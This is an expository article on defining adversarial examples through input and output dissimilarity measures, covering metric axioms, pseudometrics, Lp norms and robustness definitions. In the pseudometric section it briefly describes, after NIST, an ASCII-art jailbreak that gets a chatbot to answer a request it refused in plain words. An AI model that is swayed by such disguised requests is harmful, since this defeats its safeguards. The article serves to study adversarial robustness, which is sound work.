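# Defining adversarial examples with general measures of input and output similarity

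## Adversarial examples and what makes a measure a metric

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that closely resembles another input but produces an unacceptably different output. In most of the familiar cases, someone changes a photograph too slightly for any viewer to notice, and an image classifier puts it in the wrong category. Researchers have also constructed adversarial examples for spam filters, malware detectors, speech transcription and chatbots, where "closely resembles" must mean something different than it does for photographs. A precise definition requires a numerical measure of how different two inputs are, and a second measure for outputs. Many of the measures that people use for this purpose don't meet all the requirements of a metric, the strict mathematical notion of distance.

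A model is a function f that takes an input x from a set X and returns an output f(x) from a set Y. For an image classifier, x is a list of pixel brightness values and f(x) is one of k labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write this as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values (784 for the small images of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set). A spam filter has only two labels. The model usually computes a graded score, such as a probability for each class, and the label shows only which class scored highest.

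Most introductions use an example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. For each number in the input, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. On the scale GoogLeNet uses, 0.007 is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the result. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person could not see any difference between the two.

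Goodfellow and colleagues explain simply how such a small change can do this. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n values, the weights have average size m, and an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n. With 100,000 values and an average weight size of 0.01 (figures invented for illustration), steps of 0.007 raise the sum by 7. With more values, the sum would rise further, but no single value would change by more than 0.007. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

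The idea of adversarial examples predates the panda image. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists work by Kearns and Li from 1988 as an early instance, followed by two 2004 papers on spam filters. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that computer-vision researchers date the field from 2014 and so rediscover things that security researchers already knew. In the 2004 work, a few well-chosen changes to the words of a message got it past a linear filter and left it readable. Readability served the same purpose there as invisibility does for changes to photographs. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could search for such inputs by following the model's gradient. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples". The other group's paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; the year is that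 of a later copy), mainly targeted software that detects malicious PDF files.

### Why the definition needs two judgements

Without a limit on how much the input may change, nearly every model has an adversarial example for nearly every input, and the term no longer separates fragile models from sound ones. If the second picture in the panda case had been a photograph of a gibbon, the output would have changed just as much, but the change would have been unremarkable. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, remark that a wrong output on the altered input "may sound trivial" if that input does not resemble the original. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the same idea to test attack methods. An attack that may change the input without limit should succeed every time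 against any classifier, so one that succeeds less than 100% of the time is faulty.

We also have to judge how much the output must change. If the panda's score had slipped from 57.7% to 57.5%, the output would have changed, but no one would call that a failure. Comparing labels gives a yes-or-no answer, but some differences between labels matter little. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in many of these experiments, has separate labels for closely related breeds of dog, and Athalye and colleagues doubt that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman means much. They therefore required their ImageNet attacks to reach a particular wrong class, picked at random. A changed label can also be easy to reverse. If an input's score only just crosses the line between "malicious" and "legitimate", the defender can correct the error by shifting the line slightly, so Biggio and colleagues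 looked for inputs that the detector misclassifies with high confidence.

Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until the digits were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. They also made adversarial versions with changes roughly a sixteenth as large, and the classifier they had targeted got none of these right. Because the size of a change to the input is a poor guide to its effect on the output, a definition of adversarial examples has to state both.

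In one place, NIST requires an adversarial example both to be similar to the original sample and to alter the model's prediction. A few pages later, it describes adversarial examples as samples whose class an attacker can change, "often with only minimal perturbation", and the word "often" makes similarity optional. A formal definition can remove this inconsistency by using separate measures and thresholds for input and output similarity.

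### The four conditions

A dissimilarity measure is a function d that assigns a number d(a, b) to each pair of objects a and b, with larger numbers for pairs that are less alike. It is a metric if it also meets four conditions, or axioms, for all objects a, b and c.

Non-negativity requires that d(a, b) ≥ 0. The walking distance between two houses meets this condition, because no walk can be shorter than zero metres. The net height gained on a walk does not, because walking from a hilltop to a village 400 metres below it gives a gain of −400 metres.

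Identity requires that d(a, b) = 0 exactly when a and b are the same object. An object must have dissimilarity zero from itself, and nonzero dissimilarity from everything else. Walking distance meets both conditions. A taxi fare breaks the first if the meter starts at a fixed charge, since a ride from your door to your door still costs money. The difference between two people's ages in whole years breaks the second, since it is zero for any two people of the same age.

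A metric must be symmetric, meaning that d(a, b) = d(b, a). Straight-line distance is symmetric, but driving distance may not be if there are one-way streets. The drive to a shop may be 200 metres and the drive home 900 metres.

The triangle inequality requires that d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). If d is the length of the shortest walk between two points, stopping at b on the way from a to c can't make the trip shorter. Air fares often break this condition. A direct ticket can cost 300 euros when two tickets with a change of planes cost 120 and 90, a total of 210.

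A measure can fail one of the four conditions and meet the other three. The length of the shortest drive through one-way streets obeys the triangle inequality but isn't symmetric, because the drive back can be longer. Squared distance is non-negative, symmetric and zero only for identical points, but it breaks the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance between the ends is 4, while the squared distances between neighbours add up to only 2.

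The triangle inequality is useful in proofs because it lets one bound a quantity that is hard to compute by two that are easier. Daniely and Mehalel use it to show that a short walk downhill from an input flips the network's answer. For this, the slope must stay steep throughout a small region around the input. They prove that, with high probability, the gradient at the input has length at least C, and the gradient anywhere else in the region differs from it by a vector of length at most C/3. By the triangle inequality, the gradient then has length at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 everywhere in the region. They don't list the axioms and don't need to, because Euclidean length satisfies all of them.

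### Pseudometrics

A pseudometric is like a metric, except that different objects may have dissimilarity zero. An example is the difference in age between two people. It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality. It is zero between a person and themselves, but also between two different people of the same age.

Measures of this kind arise when objects are compared by descriptions that omit some details. Let φ map each object to its description, and let the dissimilarity of a and b be the distance between φ(a) and φ(b) under a true metric. Symmetry, non-negativity and the triangle inequality carry over. The second half of the identity condition, that zero dissimilarity implies a = b, fails if two different objects share a description. Biggio and Roli mention an example in a different context. Some malware detectors run a program and record what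 it does. If an attacker adds code that never runs, the file changes but the record stays the same, so any metric on the records assigns the two files a distance of zero.

Under a true metric, the only input at dissimilarity zero from x is x itself. A function cannot return two outputs for one input, so there are no adversarial examples when the threshold is zero. Under a pseudometric there can be, because different inputs can be at dissimilarity zero. NIST describes an attack on chatbots in which the user replaces a forbidden word with a drawing of that word made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refuses the request in plain English but answers the one with the drawing. In NIST's account, the "semantic distance" between the two prompts is precisely zero, and the chatbot should have treated them alike. The prompts are different strings of characters, so this semantic distance is at best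 a pseudometric on strings. It suits this case, since a true metric on strings would put the prompts at a nonzero distance and make it harder to state what the chatbot did wrong.

### From similarity to dissimilarity

Many tools produce a similarity score, which is larger when two objects are more alike. The usual way to convert a score s(a, b) that runs from 0 to 1 into a dissimilarity is d(a, b) = 1 − s(a, b). For example, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors is a common measure for text. Any other function that falls as s rises will rank pairs in the same order. The resulting dissimilarity may not satisfy the metric axioms, and which ones it satisfies depends on small details of the score.

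Suppose we treat messages as sets of words, define the similarity of a to b as the share of a's words that also occur in b, and let d(a, b) be one minus that similarity. If a has three words and b has the same three plus seven more, which is roughly what happens when spammers pad a message with harmless words, then d(a, b) = 0 because all of a's words are in b. But d(b, a) = 0.7, because only three of b's ten words are in a. So d is not symmetric, and it also violates the identity condition, since d(a, b) = 0 even though a and b are different messages.

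A symmetric similarity score s can still give a dissimilarity, 1 − s, that violates the triangle inequality. If s is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two messages, "cheap watches" has similarity 2/3 to both "cheap" and "watches", so its dissimilarity to each is 1/3. But "cheap" and "watches" share no words, so their dissimilarity is 1, which is more than 1/3 + 1/3. If s is instead the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two messages together, the dissimilarities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which satisfy the triangle inequality. Dissimilarities from this second score always satisfy it, though few people would consider that when choosing between the two formulas.

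How much this matters depends on how d is used. If d is used only to decide which inputs count as similar to x, converting it changes nothing as long as the threshold is converted in the same way. For example, a squared distance of at most 0.01 picks out the same points as a distance of at most 0.1, even though squared distance, unlike distance, is not a metric. But a conversion can affect an argument that adds dissimilarities together, like Daniely and Mehalel's.

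### "Distance metric" as a loose term

In machine-learning papers, "metric" often means any number used to judge a result, so the word alone doesn't imply the four axioms. Athalye and colleagues use it in two senses within a page. They require an adversarial example to be close to the original under "some distance metric", without giving axioms, and they describe misclassification as a less meaningful "metric" on ImageNet. Their distance measures are true metrics, so the loose wording does no harm there.

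Biggio and colleagues write of a "distance measure" and explicitly require only that its values not be negative. They say the choice depends on the application and that the measure should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. They also score how near an attack lies to known legitimate files, using "any suitable distance function". One of the two versions they work out uses squared Euclidean distance, which violates the triangle inequality. This doesn't affect their search procedure, because it never adds two distances together.

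Security engineers naturally measure an attacker's effort, which need not be symmetric. In the PDF files that Biggio and colleagues studied, an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it. They handle such cases with a separate rule that certain features may only increase, and they leave the distance measure unchanged. Building the rule into the measure instead would make the effort low from a short file to a padded version of it and infinite in the other direction. That measure would be a sensible description of what the attacker can do, but it would not be a metric, because a metric must be symmetric.

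## The general definition and its conditions

Take a model f from inputs X to outputs Y, an input measure d_X with a threshold ε, and an output measure d_Y with a threshold δ. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if

d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε and d_Y(f(x), f(x′)) ≥ δ.

The first inequality requires x′ to be in the neighbourhood of x, the set of inputs that count as similar to x. The second requires the output to change enough to count as a failure. For the panda, d_X is the largest change to any single input value and ε is 0.007. The output measure d_Y is 0 if the two labels are the same and 1 if they differ, and δ is 1. For a model that predicts house prices, d_Y could be the difference in euros and δ could be 20,000.

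Under this definition, an input is adversarial only in relation to another input. If d_X or d_Y is asymmetric, x′ can be adversarial for x without x being adversarial for x′.

### A worked case with an asymmetric measure

This example reuses the word-sharing measure for padded spam, where d_X(x, x′) is the share of x's words that are missing from x′. Suppose a filter gives each message a spam score between 0 and 1, d_Y is the difference between two scores, ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.5. The scores below are invented.

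| Message | Text | Spam score |
|---|---|---|
| a | cheap watches here | 0.95 |
| b | cheap watches here minutes from Tuesday's budget meeting are attached | 0.10 |
| c | minutes from Tuesday's budget meeting are attached | 0.05 |

Three messages make six ordered pairs.

| Original x | Changed x′ | d_X(x, x′) | d_Y(f(x), f(x′)) | Is x′ adversarial for x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 0 | 0.85 | yes |
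| b | a | 0.7 | 0.85 | no |
| a | c | 1 | 0.90 | no |
| c | a | 1 | 0.90 | no |
| b | c | 0.3 | 0.05 | no |
| c | b | 0 | 0.05 | no |

Message b is adversarial for a because it keeps the whole sales pitch but scores far lower. But a is not adversarial for b, because going from b to a deletes seven words out of ten and leaves only advertising, which a sound filter should score higher.

This measure also breaks the triangle inequality, because the dissimilarity from a to c is 1, while those from a to b and from b to c add up to only 0.3. This doesn't affect any of the six verdicts. Each verdict depends on two numbers for one ordered pair, while the triangle inequality relates the dissimilarities of three pairs. For example, b would still be adversarial for a if d_X(a, c) were 0.25 or 40. Breaking the inequality can matter for proofs such as Daniely and Mehalel's. *LipSim* (2023), a paper on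 image-similarity measures, describes a robustness guarantee whose proof needs both symmetry and the triangle inequality.

### What the inputs, measures and thresholds must satisfy

One can evaluate the two inequalities for any functions d_X and d_Y, but the result is useful only if the functions meet conditions that are weaker than the metric axioms in some ways and stronger in others.

x′ must be an input that the model could actually receive. An image file cannot store a pixel that is 0.007 brighter than the maximum, so Szegedy and colleagues searched only among images whose values all lay between 0 and 1. Changing a few bytes of a malicious program can stop it from running, and a detector that passes the broken file has let nothing harmful through. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) explicitly includes this requirement in its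 definition as the "admissibility constraint". The set of admissible inputs can be much smaller than the set of inputs the model accepts. In some of the work the paper reviews, the attacker changes a description of a scene, such as the positions of its objects, and a renderer turns the description into a picture, so every x′ is a picture of a possible scene.

Every input should also be at least as similar to itself as any other input is. Some common similarity scores, such as the dot product of two vectors, break this rule. The dot product of (1, 0) with itself is 1, but with (3, 0) it is 3. If we count scores of 2 or more as similar, the neighbourhood of (1, 0) contains (3, 0) but not (1, 0) itself. A proof that there are no failures in the neighbourhood would then not cover the unchanged input.

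An input can also be adversarial for itself if d_Y gives an output a nonzero dissimilarity to itself. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, compares two lists of probabilities, and for identical lists it is zero only if a single class has all the probability. For (0.5, 0.5) and itself it is about 0.69, so with δ = 0.6 an unchanged input would count as a failure. Requiring d_X(x, x) = 0 for every input and d_Y(y, y) = 0 for every output prevents both problems. The chatbot prompt with the drawn word shows that the definition does not need the other half of the identity axiom, which requires different objects to have nonzero dissimilarity.

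If a measure is asymmetric, the definition has to fix the order of its arguments. Here the original comes first in both measures. The order can change the result under KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. If the output moves from (0.98, 0.02) to (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.60 with the original output first and 1.27 with it second. With δ = 1, the change is acceptable in the first order and a failure in the second. Dreossi and colleagues use both orders when they restate an attack designed to survive shifts and rotations of an image. This makes no difference if the distance is symmetric, but it would make the condition ambiguous with a divergence such as KL.

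Extreme thresholds can also make the definition useless. If δ is zero, every input in the neighbourhood of x is adversarial for x, including x itself. If δ is larger than any value d_Y can take, no input is adversarial for any model. If ε is larger than any value d_X can take, the neighbourhood contains every input, including the photograph of a gibbon. People have to choose thresholds between these extremes that are meaningful for the task, and a threshold chosen for one measure can't simply be reused for another. For example, ε = 0.2 allows one word in five to be missing under the spam measure, but allows no changes under a measure that counts changed words.

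The remaining condition, label preservation, concerns the task as well as the measures. It requires inputs within ε of x to have the same correct answer as x. For graded outputs, the condition becomes d_Y(c(x), c(x′)) < δ for every admissible x′ in the neighbourhood, where c(x) is the correct answer given by an oracle, often a human judge. A perfect model, with f = c, has an adversarial example at x exactly when label preservation fails there. We can therefore test a choice of d_X and ε by checking whether a perfect model would have any adversarial examples.

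The spam measure fails this test. Any message that contains the words "cheap", "watches" and "here" has dissimilarity zero from message a, including a warning from the IT department that quotes the advertisement. A filter that blocks the advertisement and delivers the warning handles both correctly, but the warning still counts as an adversarial example for the advertisement. Fixing this would require limiting the added words as well as the missing ones, or adding a measure of meaning.

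*Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) identifies the same problem in published attacks on language models. A small edit to a sentence on the border between two sentiments may rightly change its classification. In one attack on a translation system, the attacker wanted the German words for "dog sits" to appear in the output, and changed an English sentence about a toddler cooking into one about a dog sitting. The German correctly translated the inserted words. The paper also cites a survey by Jia and Liang in which people sometimes changed their answers when they read the altered text.

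Without label preservation, the definition can also miss real errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an input x′ an "invariance-based adversarial example" when the model gives the same output for x′ as for x but the oracle's answer has changed. In this case d_Y(f(x), f(x′)) is zero, so x′ isn't adversarial for x under the two-measure definition, even if the mistake is serious.

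Label preservation can't hold at every possible input. We can turn a digital photograph of a cat into one of a dog, with the same dimensions and 256 brightness levels, by moving every value toward its target one level at a time, which takes at most 255 steps. If each step is within ε and preserves the correct label, the two photographs must have the same correct label. But their labels differ, so the condition must fail at some step, presumably among blends that no one could label with confidence. In practice, people who rely on label preservation assume it only for the inputs they expect a model to receive.

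### Earlier general definitions

Dreossi and colleagues wanted one definition to serve both machine learning and formal verification, the field in which engineers prove that a system meets a written specification. Given x, the attacker looks for an x* that meets three constraints:

- Admissibility: x* belongs to the set of allowed inputs.
- Distance: D(μ(x, x*), α) holds, meaning that x* is no further than α from x according to μ.
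- Target behaviour: A(x, x*, β) holds, meaning that the change from x to x* has altered the model's behaviour by at least β.

They allow μ to be a "distance, risk, or divergence function" and require only that it be non-negative. One form they give for the third constraint is L(f(x), f(x*)) ≥ β, where L is a loss that compares two outputs. If we rename μ, α, L and β as d_X, ε, d_Y and δ, this becomes the two-measure definition with an explicit set of admissible inputs.

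Their third constraint is broader than a comparison of two outputs because it can refer to the whole system around the model. For instance, it can require that a car steered with the model's help break a safety rule. Some other cases do fit the two-measure form, even though they seem not to. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, say "gibbon". We can set d_Y(u, v) = 1 if v is "gibbon" and u is not, and 0 otherwise. This measure is asymmetric, since d_Y("panda", "gibbon") = 1 but d_Y("gibbon", "panda") = 0.

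Dreossi and colleagues restate nineteen published attacks and verification methods in this form. Eleven of them limit the input change with an Lp norm, so most don't use the freedom to choose a divergence for μ. Dreossi and colleagues also describe two ways to turn the definition into a search. The attacker can look for the smallest α that achieves the desired change in behaviour, or fix α and look for the largest β.

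Henderson and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold on the input by dividing one change by the other. Their adversarial gain is

d_Y(f(x), f(x′)) / d_X(x, x′),

where both measures may work on feature vectors computed from the texts. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers call a system stable if a small disturbance produces a proportionally small response. It suits language because an attacker who rewrites half a sentence should expect a different output, and the large denominator makes allowance for this.

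In a test on film reviews, Henderson and colleagues measured input changes by the cosine distance between sentence embeddings and output changes by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. They use the term "distance metrics" loosely, since this divergence violates the triangle inequality. The average gain was 0.85 for pairs of real reviews and 13.75 for pairs produced by an attack that swaps or adds words. The confidence interval around 13.75 runs from −1.93 to 25.32, although gain is a ratio of two non-negative numbers and can't be negative. A few very large gains probably dominate the average.

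Very small denominators produce such gains. When the attacker added the words "fiorentino brio" to "a benign but forgettable sci fi diversion", the classifier went from 98% negative to 98% positive. The distance between the two embeddings was 0.0, and Henderson and colleagues list the gain as infinite. The two-measure definition still applies to this pair, since the input distance of 0 is at most ε and the output change of 0.60 exceeds any smaller δ.

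Elsewhere they add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which can then determine the result. One attack on a summarisation model has an input change of 0.00, an output change of 0.46 and a gain of 4,693.82. These figures imply a denominator of about 0.0001. With a constant ten times larger, the gain would have been about 460.

If a pair meets the two-measure definition and its input dissimilarity isn't zero, its gain is at least δ/ε. The converse doesn't hold, since an output change of 0.001 after an input change of 0.00001 gives a gain of 100, but no one would call it a failure. Henderson and colleagues accept that a high gain alone does not prove a mistake, so they compare it with the gains typical of real data. This comparison also helps judge whether a change to the input preserved the correct label. When the attacker added "cram cheesy" to a sentence praising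 an actor's best screen work, the predicted label flipped, but the gain was only 1.34, close to the average for real reviews, and the new words may well have changed the sentence's meaning.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, generalise the measure of output similarity but keep Lp distance for inputs. SHAP scores credit each input feature with a share of a model's prediction, and Létoffé and colleagues wanted to study them both for classifiers and for regression models, which output a number. They define a similarity predicate, a yes-or-no test of whether two outputs count as the same. Two classes pass if they are equal, and two numbers pass if they differ by at most δ. An input is adversarial for x if its Lp distance from x is at most ε and the model's outputs for the two inputs fail the test.

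In their version, a difference of exactly δ is acceptable, but under the definition at the start of this section it is a failure. They set δ to 0 for classifiers, which works only with their convention, because under this section's definition a δ of 0 would make every neighbour an adversarial example.

Létoffé and colleagues also define a constrained adversarial example, in which some features must keep their values. In one of their examples, with a free constant set to 0.5, the model has two features that can each be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 for (1, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (0, 1). An attacker who starts from (1, 1) and may change only one feature can change the output only by changing the first. If the first feature must keep its value, there is no adversarial example.

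### Three readings of "wrong output"

The two-measure definition compares the new output with the old one. This is practical, because it requires no knowledge of the correct answer, but a changed output is not always a wrong one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort earlier definitions by the answer with which they compare f(x′):

- Prediction change: x′ is a failure if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
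- Error region: x′ is a failure if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), its own correct answer.
- Corrupted instance: x′ is a failure if f(x′) ≠ c(x). This treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, and the model ought to recover the answer for the undamaged original.

Suppose a door should open for anyone with a badge, but the model controlling it has learned to require both a badge and a uniform. Let two people count as similar if they differ in one of these items.

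| Original x | Changed x′ | Model on x, x′ | Correct on x, x′ | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| badge and uniform | uniform only | open, shut | open, shut | failure | no failure | failure |
| badge and uniform | badge only | open, shut | open, open | failure | failure | failure |
| badge only | badge and uniform | shut, open | open, open | failure | no failure | no failure |
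| badge only | neither | shut, shut | open, shut | no failure | no failure | failure |

The definitions disagree most clearly in the first row, where the person has only a uniform. The door correctly stays shut, but this is a failure under two of the three definitions. Label preservation does not hold here, because removing the badge changes the correct answer. In the third row, the model is wrong about the original and becomes right, but this improvement is a failure under the prediction-change definition.

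The three definitions agree whenever f(x) = c(x) and c(x) = c(x′), because they all compare f(x′) with the same label. The second equality is label preservation, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both equalities usually hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice. Their argument is reasonable for image classifiers whose inputs change imperceptibly, but less reliable for text, where one word can reverse the meaning.

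Even when all three indicate a failure, the model may have been wrong before the attack. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) mentions that a prediction can switch from one wrong class to another. For example, a classifier might call a Doberman a German shepherd and, after a small change to the image, a poodle. Researchers who want to count only the errors that an attack causes have to leave out inputs the model already got wrong.

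Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition and show how much it can differ from the prediction-change definition. They study rules that answer "yes" only if every condition on a list holds, and apply them to random strings of yes-or-no features. They measure robustness as the average number of features an attacker must flip. If the learned rule has k conditions, changing its prediction takes k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ flips on average. Reaching an error takes at most one more than the number of conditions in the shorter of the two rules, learned or true.

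Suppose the true rule has 5 conditions and the learned rule has those 5 plus 95 unnecessary ones. The prediction-change figure is about 50 flips, which looks very robust, but the error-region figure is at most 6. The learned rule almost certainly outputs "no" on a random string, and an attacker has to satisfy all 100 conditions to change that. To cause an error, the attacker only has to satisfy the 5 real conditions, because the correct answer then becomes "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no".

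The drawback of the error-region definition is that it requires the correct answer for x′. A dataset includes labels for the original inputs, but nobody can label every input in their neighbourhoods. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other two definitions may serve as approximations when the correct answer for x′ is unavailable. Like the prediction-change definition, the two-measure definition tests for a change in the model's output without using the correct answer, so a change it detects is an error only to the extent that the model was right about x and the neighbourhood preserves the label.

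### Robustness at one input and robustness everywhere

A model is locally robust at x if no admissible input is adversarial for x. Dreossi and colleagues note that their definition is local in this sense. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on proving local robustness with autonomous vehicles in mind. They start from an input that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that no small change makes the network misclassify it. Such a proof certifies robustness only at that input.

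Global robustness means local robustness at every input, which is usually too strict a requirement for a classifier that outputs only labels. If the model labels the cat and dog photographs differently, its label must change at some step on the path between them, and the images before and after that step differ by a single brightness level. If ε allows that difference, each image is adversarial for the other. A classifier that gives every image the same label is globally robust but useless.

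Models with graded outputs can avoid this, because a score can rise from 0 to 1 in many small steps. If the gain is at most a constant C for every pair of different inputs, an input change of at most ε changes the output by at most Cε. When Cε is below δ, the model has no adversarial examples. A model with such a bound is called Lipschitz continuous.

For labels, researchers usually settle for a statement about a population of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define adversarial risk as the probability that an input drawn from the distribution has an adversarial example within ε. Blends of cat and dog hardly affect this probability because they almost never occur. But a model can have low adversarial risk and still fail every time on one rare and important kind of input, so low risk can't replace a certificate where a particular input matters.

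The risk can also be far higher than a model's ordinary error rate. Diochnos and colleagues consider strings of n random bits and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. They calculate that an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits (about 117 when n is 10,000) can reach an error from at least half of all strings. The result holds for every task on such strings, but they point out that it does not extend to distributions that produce images or voices.

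## Lp norms as a special case

Most research on adversarial examples chooses the two measures in the same way. Every input is a list of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. The input measure d_X(x, x′) is an Lp norm of the difference x′ − x, and the output measure d_Y is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. With δ = 1, the general definition becomes

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

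The first inequality is the usual threat model, which specifies the changed inputs an attacker may use. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) also require the model to label x correctly.

### The norms and their neighbourhoods

For a difference v with entries v₁, …, vₙ and any p ≥ 1, the Lp norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

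The common choices are:

- L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- L2, the Euclidean length of v.
- L∞, the size of the largest single change, which the formula approaches as p grows.
- L0, the number of entries that change at all. The name is a convention, since the formula has no value at p = 0.

If v = (0.3, 0, −0.4), its L0 size is 2, its L1 size 0.7, its L2 size 0.5 and its L∞ size 0.4.

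When x has two coordinates, its L∞ neighbourhood is a square, its L2 neighbourhood is a disc, and its L1 neighbourhood is a square rotated by 45 degrees. The L0 neighbourhood with ε = 1 is a cross, because either coordinate, but not both, may change by any amount.

When an input has thousands of values, the choice of norm matters more than these drawings suggest. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Two common thresholds for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Moving every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit but has an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. A change of 0.5 to a single value is within the L2 limit but about 16 times the L∞ limit. Neither neighbourhood contains the other, so certifying robustness in one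 leaves much of the other uncertified.

### What a norm adds to a metric

A norm gives every vector a size that satisfies three conditions: only the zero vector has size zero, multiplying a vector by a number c multiplies its size by |c|, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Every norm yields a metric through d(x, x′) = ‖x′ − x‖. The metric is symmetric, for example, because x − x′ is −1 times x′ − x, so it has the same size.

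Not every metric comes from a norm. L0 gives a metric, which obeys the triangle inequality because an entry that differs between a and c must also differ between a and b or between b and c. But L0 is not a norm, because doubling a nonzero vector doesn't double the number of its nonzero entries.

For p below 1, the formula violates the triangle inequality. With p = 1/2, the unit steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size (1 + 1)² = 4. Removing the outer power 1/p fixes this, since the three sizes are then 1, 1 and 2. As with squared distance, converting the threshold, here from ε to √ε, keeps the neighbourhoods the same.

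A norm also has practical advantages that the metric axioms don't guarantee. For example, the neighbourhood has the same shape at every input, because ‖x′ − x‖ depends only on the difference x′ − x. Walking distance can also be a metric, but the area within a kilometre's walk of a house depends on the streets around it.

The neighbourhood is also convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. This does not hold for L0, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) each differ from the origin in one entry, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), differs in two. Convexity makes it easier to search a neighbourhood and to prove something about all of it.

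Finally, the common norms make projection easy. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the model's error. Whenever a step leaves the neighbourhood, the attack projects the input back to the nearest point inside it. Under L∞, this means limiting each coordinate of the change to between −ε and ε, so with ε = 0.1 the change (0.3, 0, −0.4) becomes (0.1, 0, −0.1). Under L2, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε, which gives (0.06, 0, −0.08). If d_X is itself a neural network, as in learned measures of visual similarity, finding the nearest allowed point can be hard.

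### Small changes and a linear score

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.01. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues describe for linear models moves every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, the largest increase possible within the budget.

The same budget has a very different effect under another norm. An L2 budget of 0.01 lets the attacker move every input by about 0.0003, which raises the score by 0.32 in total. An L1 budget of 0.01 raises the score by at most 0.01, however the attacker divides it.

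The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If the attacker raised or lowered each input by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.32 instead of 10. A linear model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under a much smaller change aligned with its weights.

When the weights are random, the score is typically about ‖x‖ times the size of one weight, and an L2 change of length 1 can move it by about √n times that size. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a change of about ‖x‖/√n, or 3% of the input's length when n is 1,000. Daniely and Mehalel prove that convolutional networks, long the usual type for images, are also vulnerable to changes of this order when their weights are random. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of this order changes the answer. Their theorem covers only untrained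 networks and does not specify the constant factors.

Trained networks are harder to describe this way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation on networks made up of many linear pieces. The explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece, but the line between them crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The calculation for a linear model therefore can't simply carry over to these networks. The number of pieces doesn't show how far the score departs from a linear one, though, because a graph made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight.

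### Large changes that people overlook

Sharif and colleagues ask whether a small Lp distance is necessary for two images to look alike, and whether it is sufficient. It would be necessary if every pair of similar-looking images had a small distance.

Two changes to a picture can have almost the same Lp size even when people would notice only one of them. Suppose a colour picture is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, with a black left half and a white right half. Moving the edge between the halves by one pixel changes 3,000 values by the maximum amount of 1, which gives an L2 size of about 55. Nobody would notice, since the edge has moved by a thousandth of the picture's width. Adding a black square 32 pixels wide in the middle of the white half also gives an L2 size of about 55, but anyone would see it. Both changes have an L∞ size of 1.

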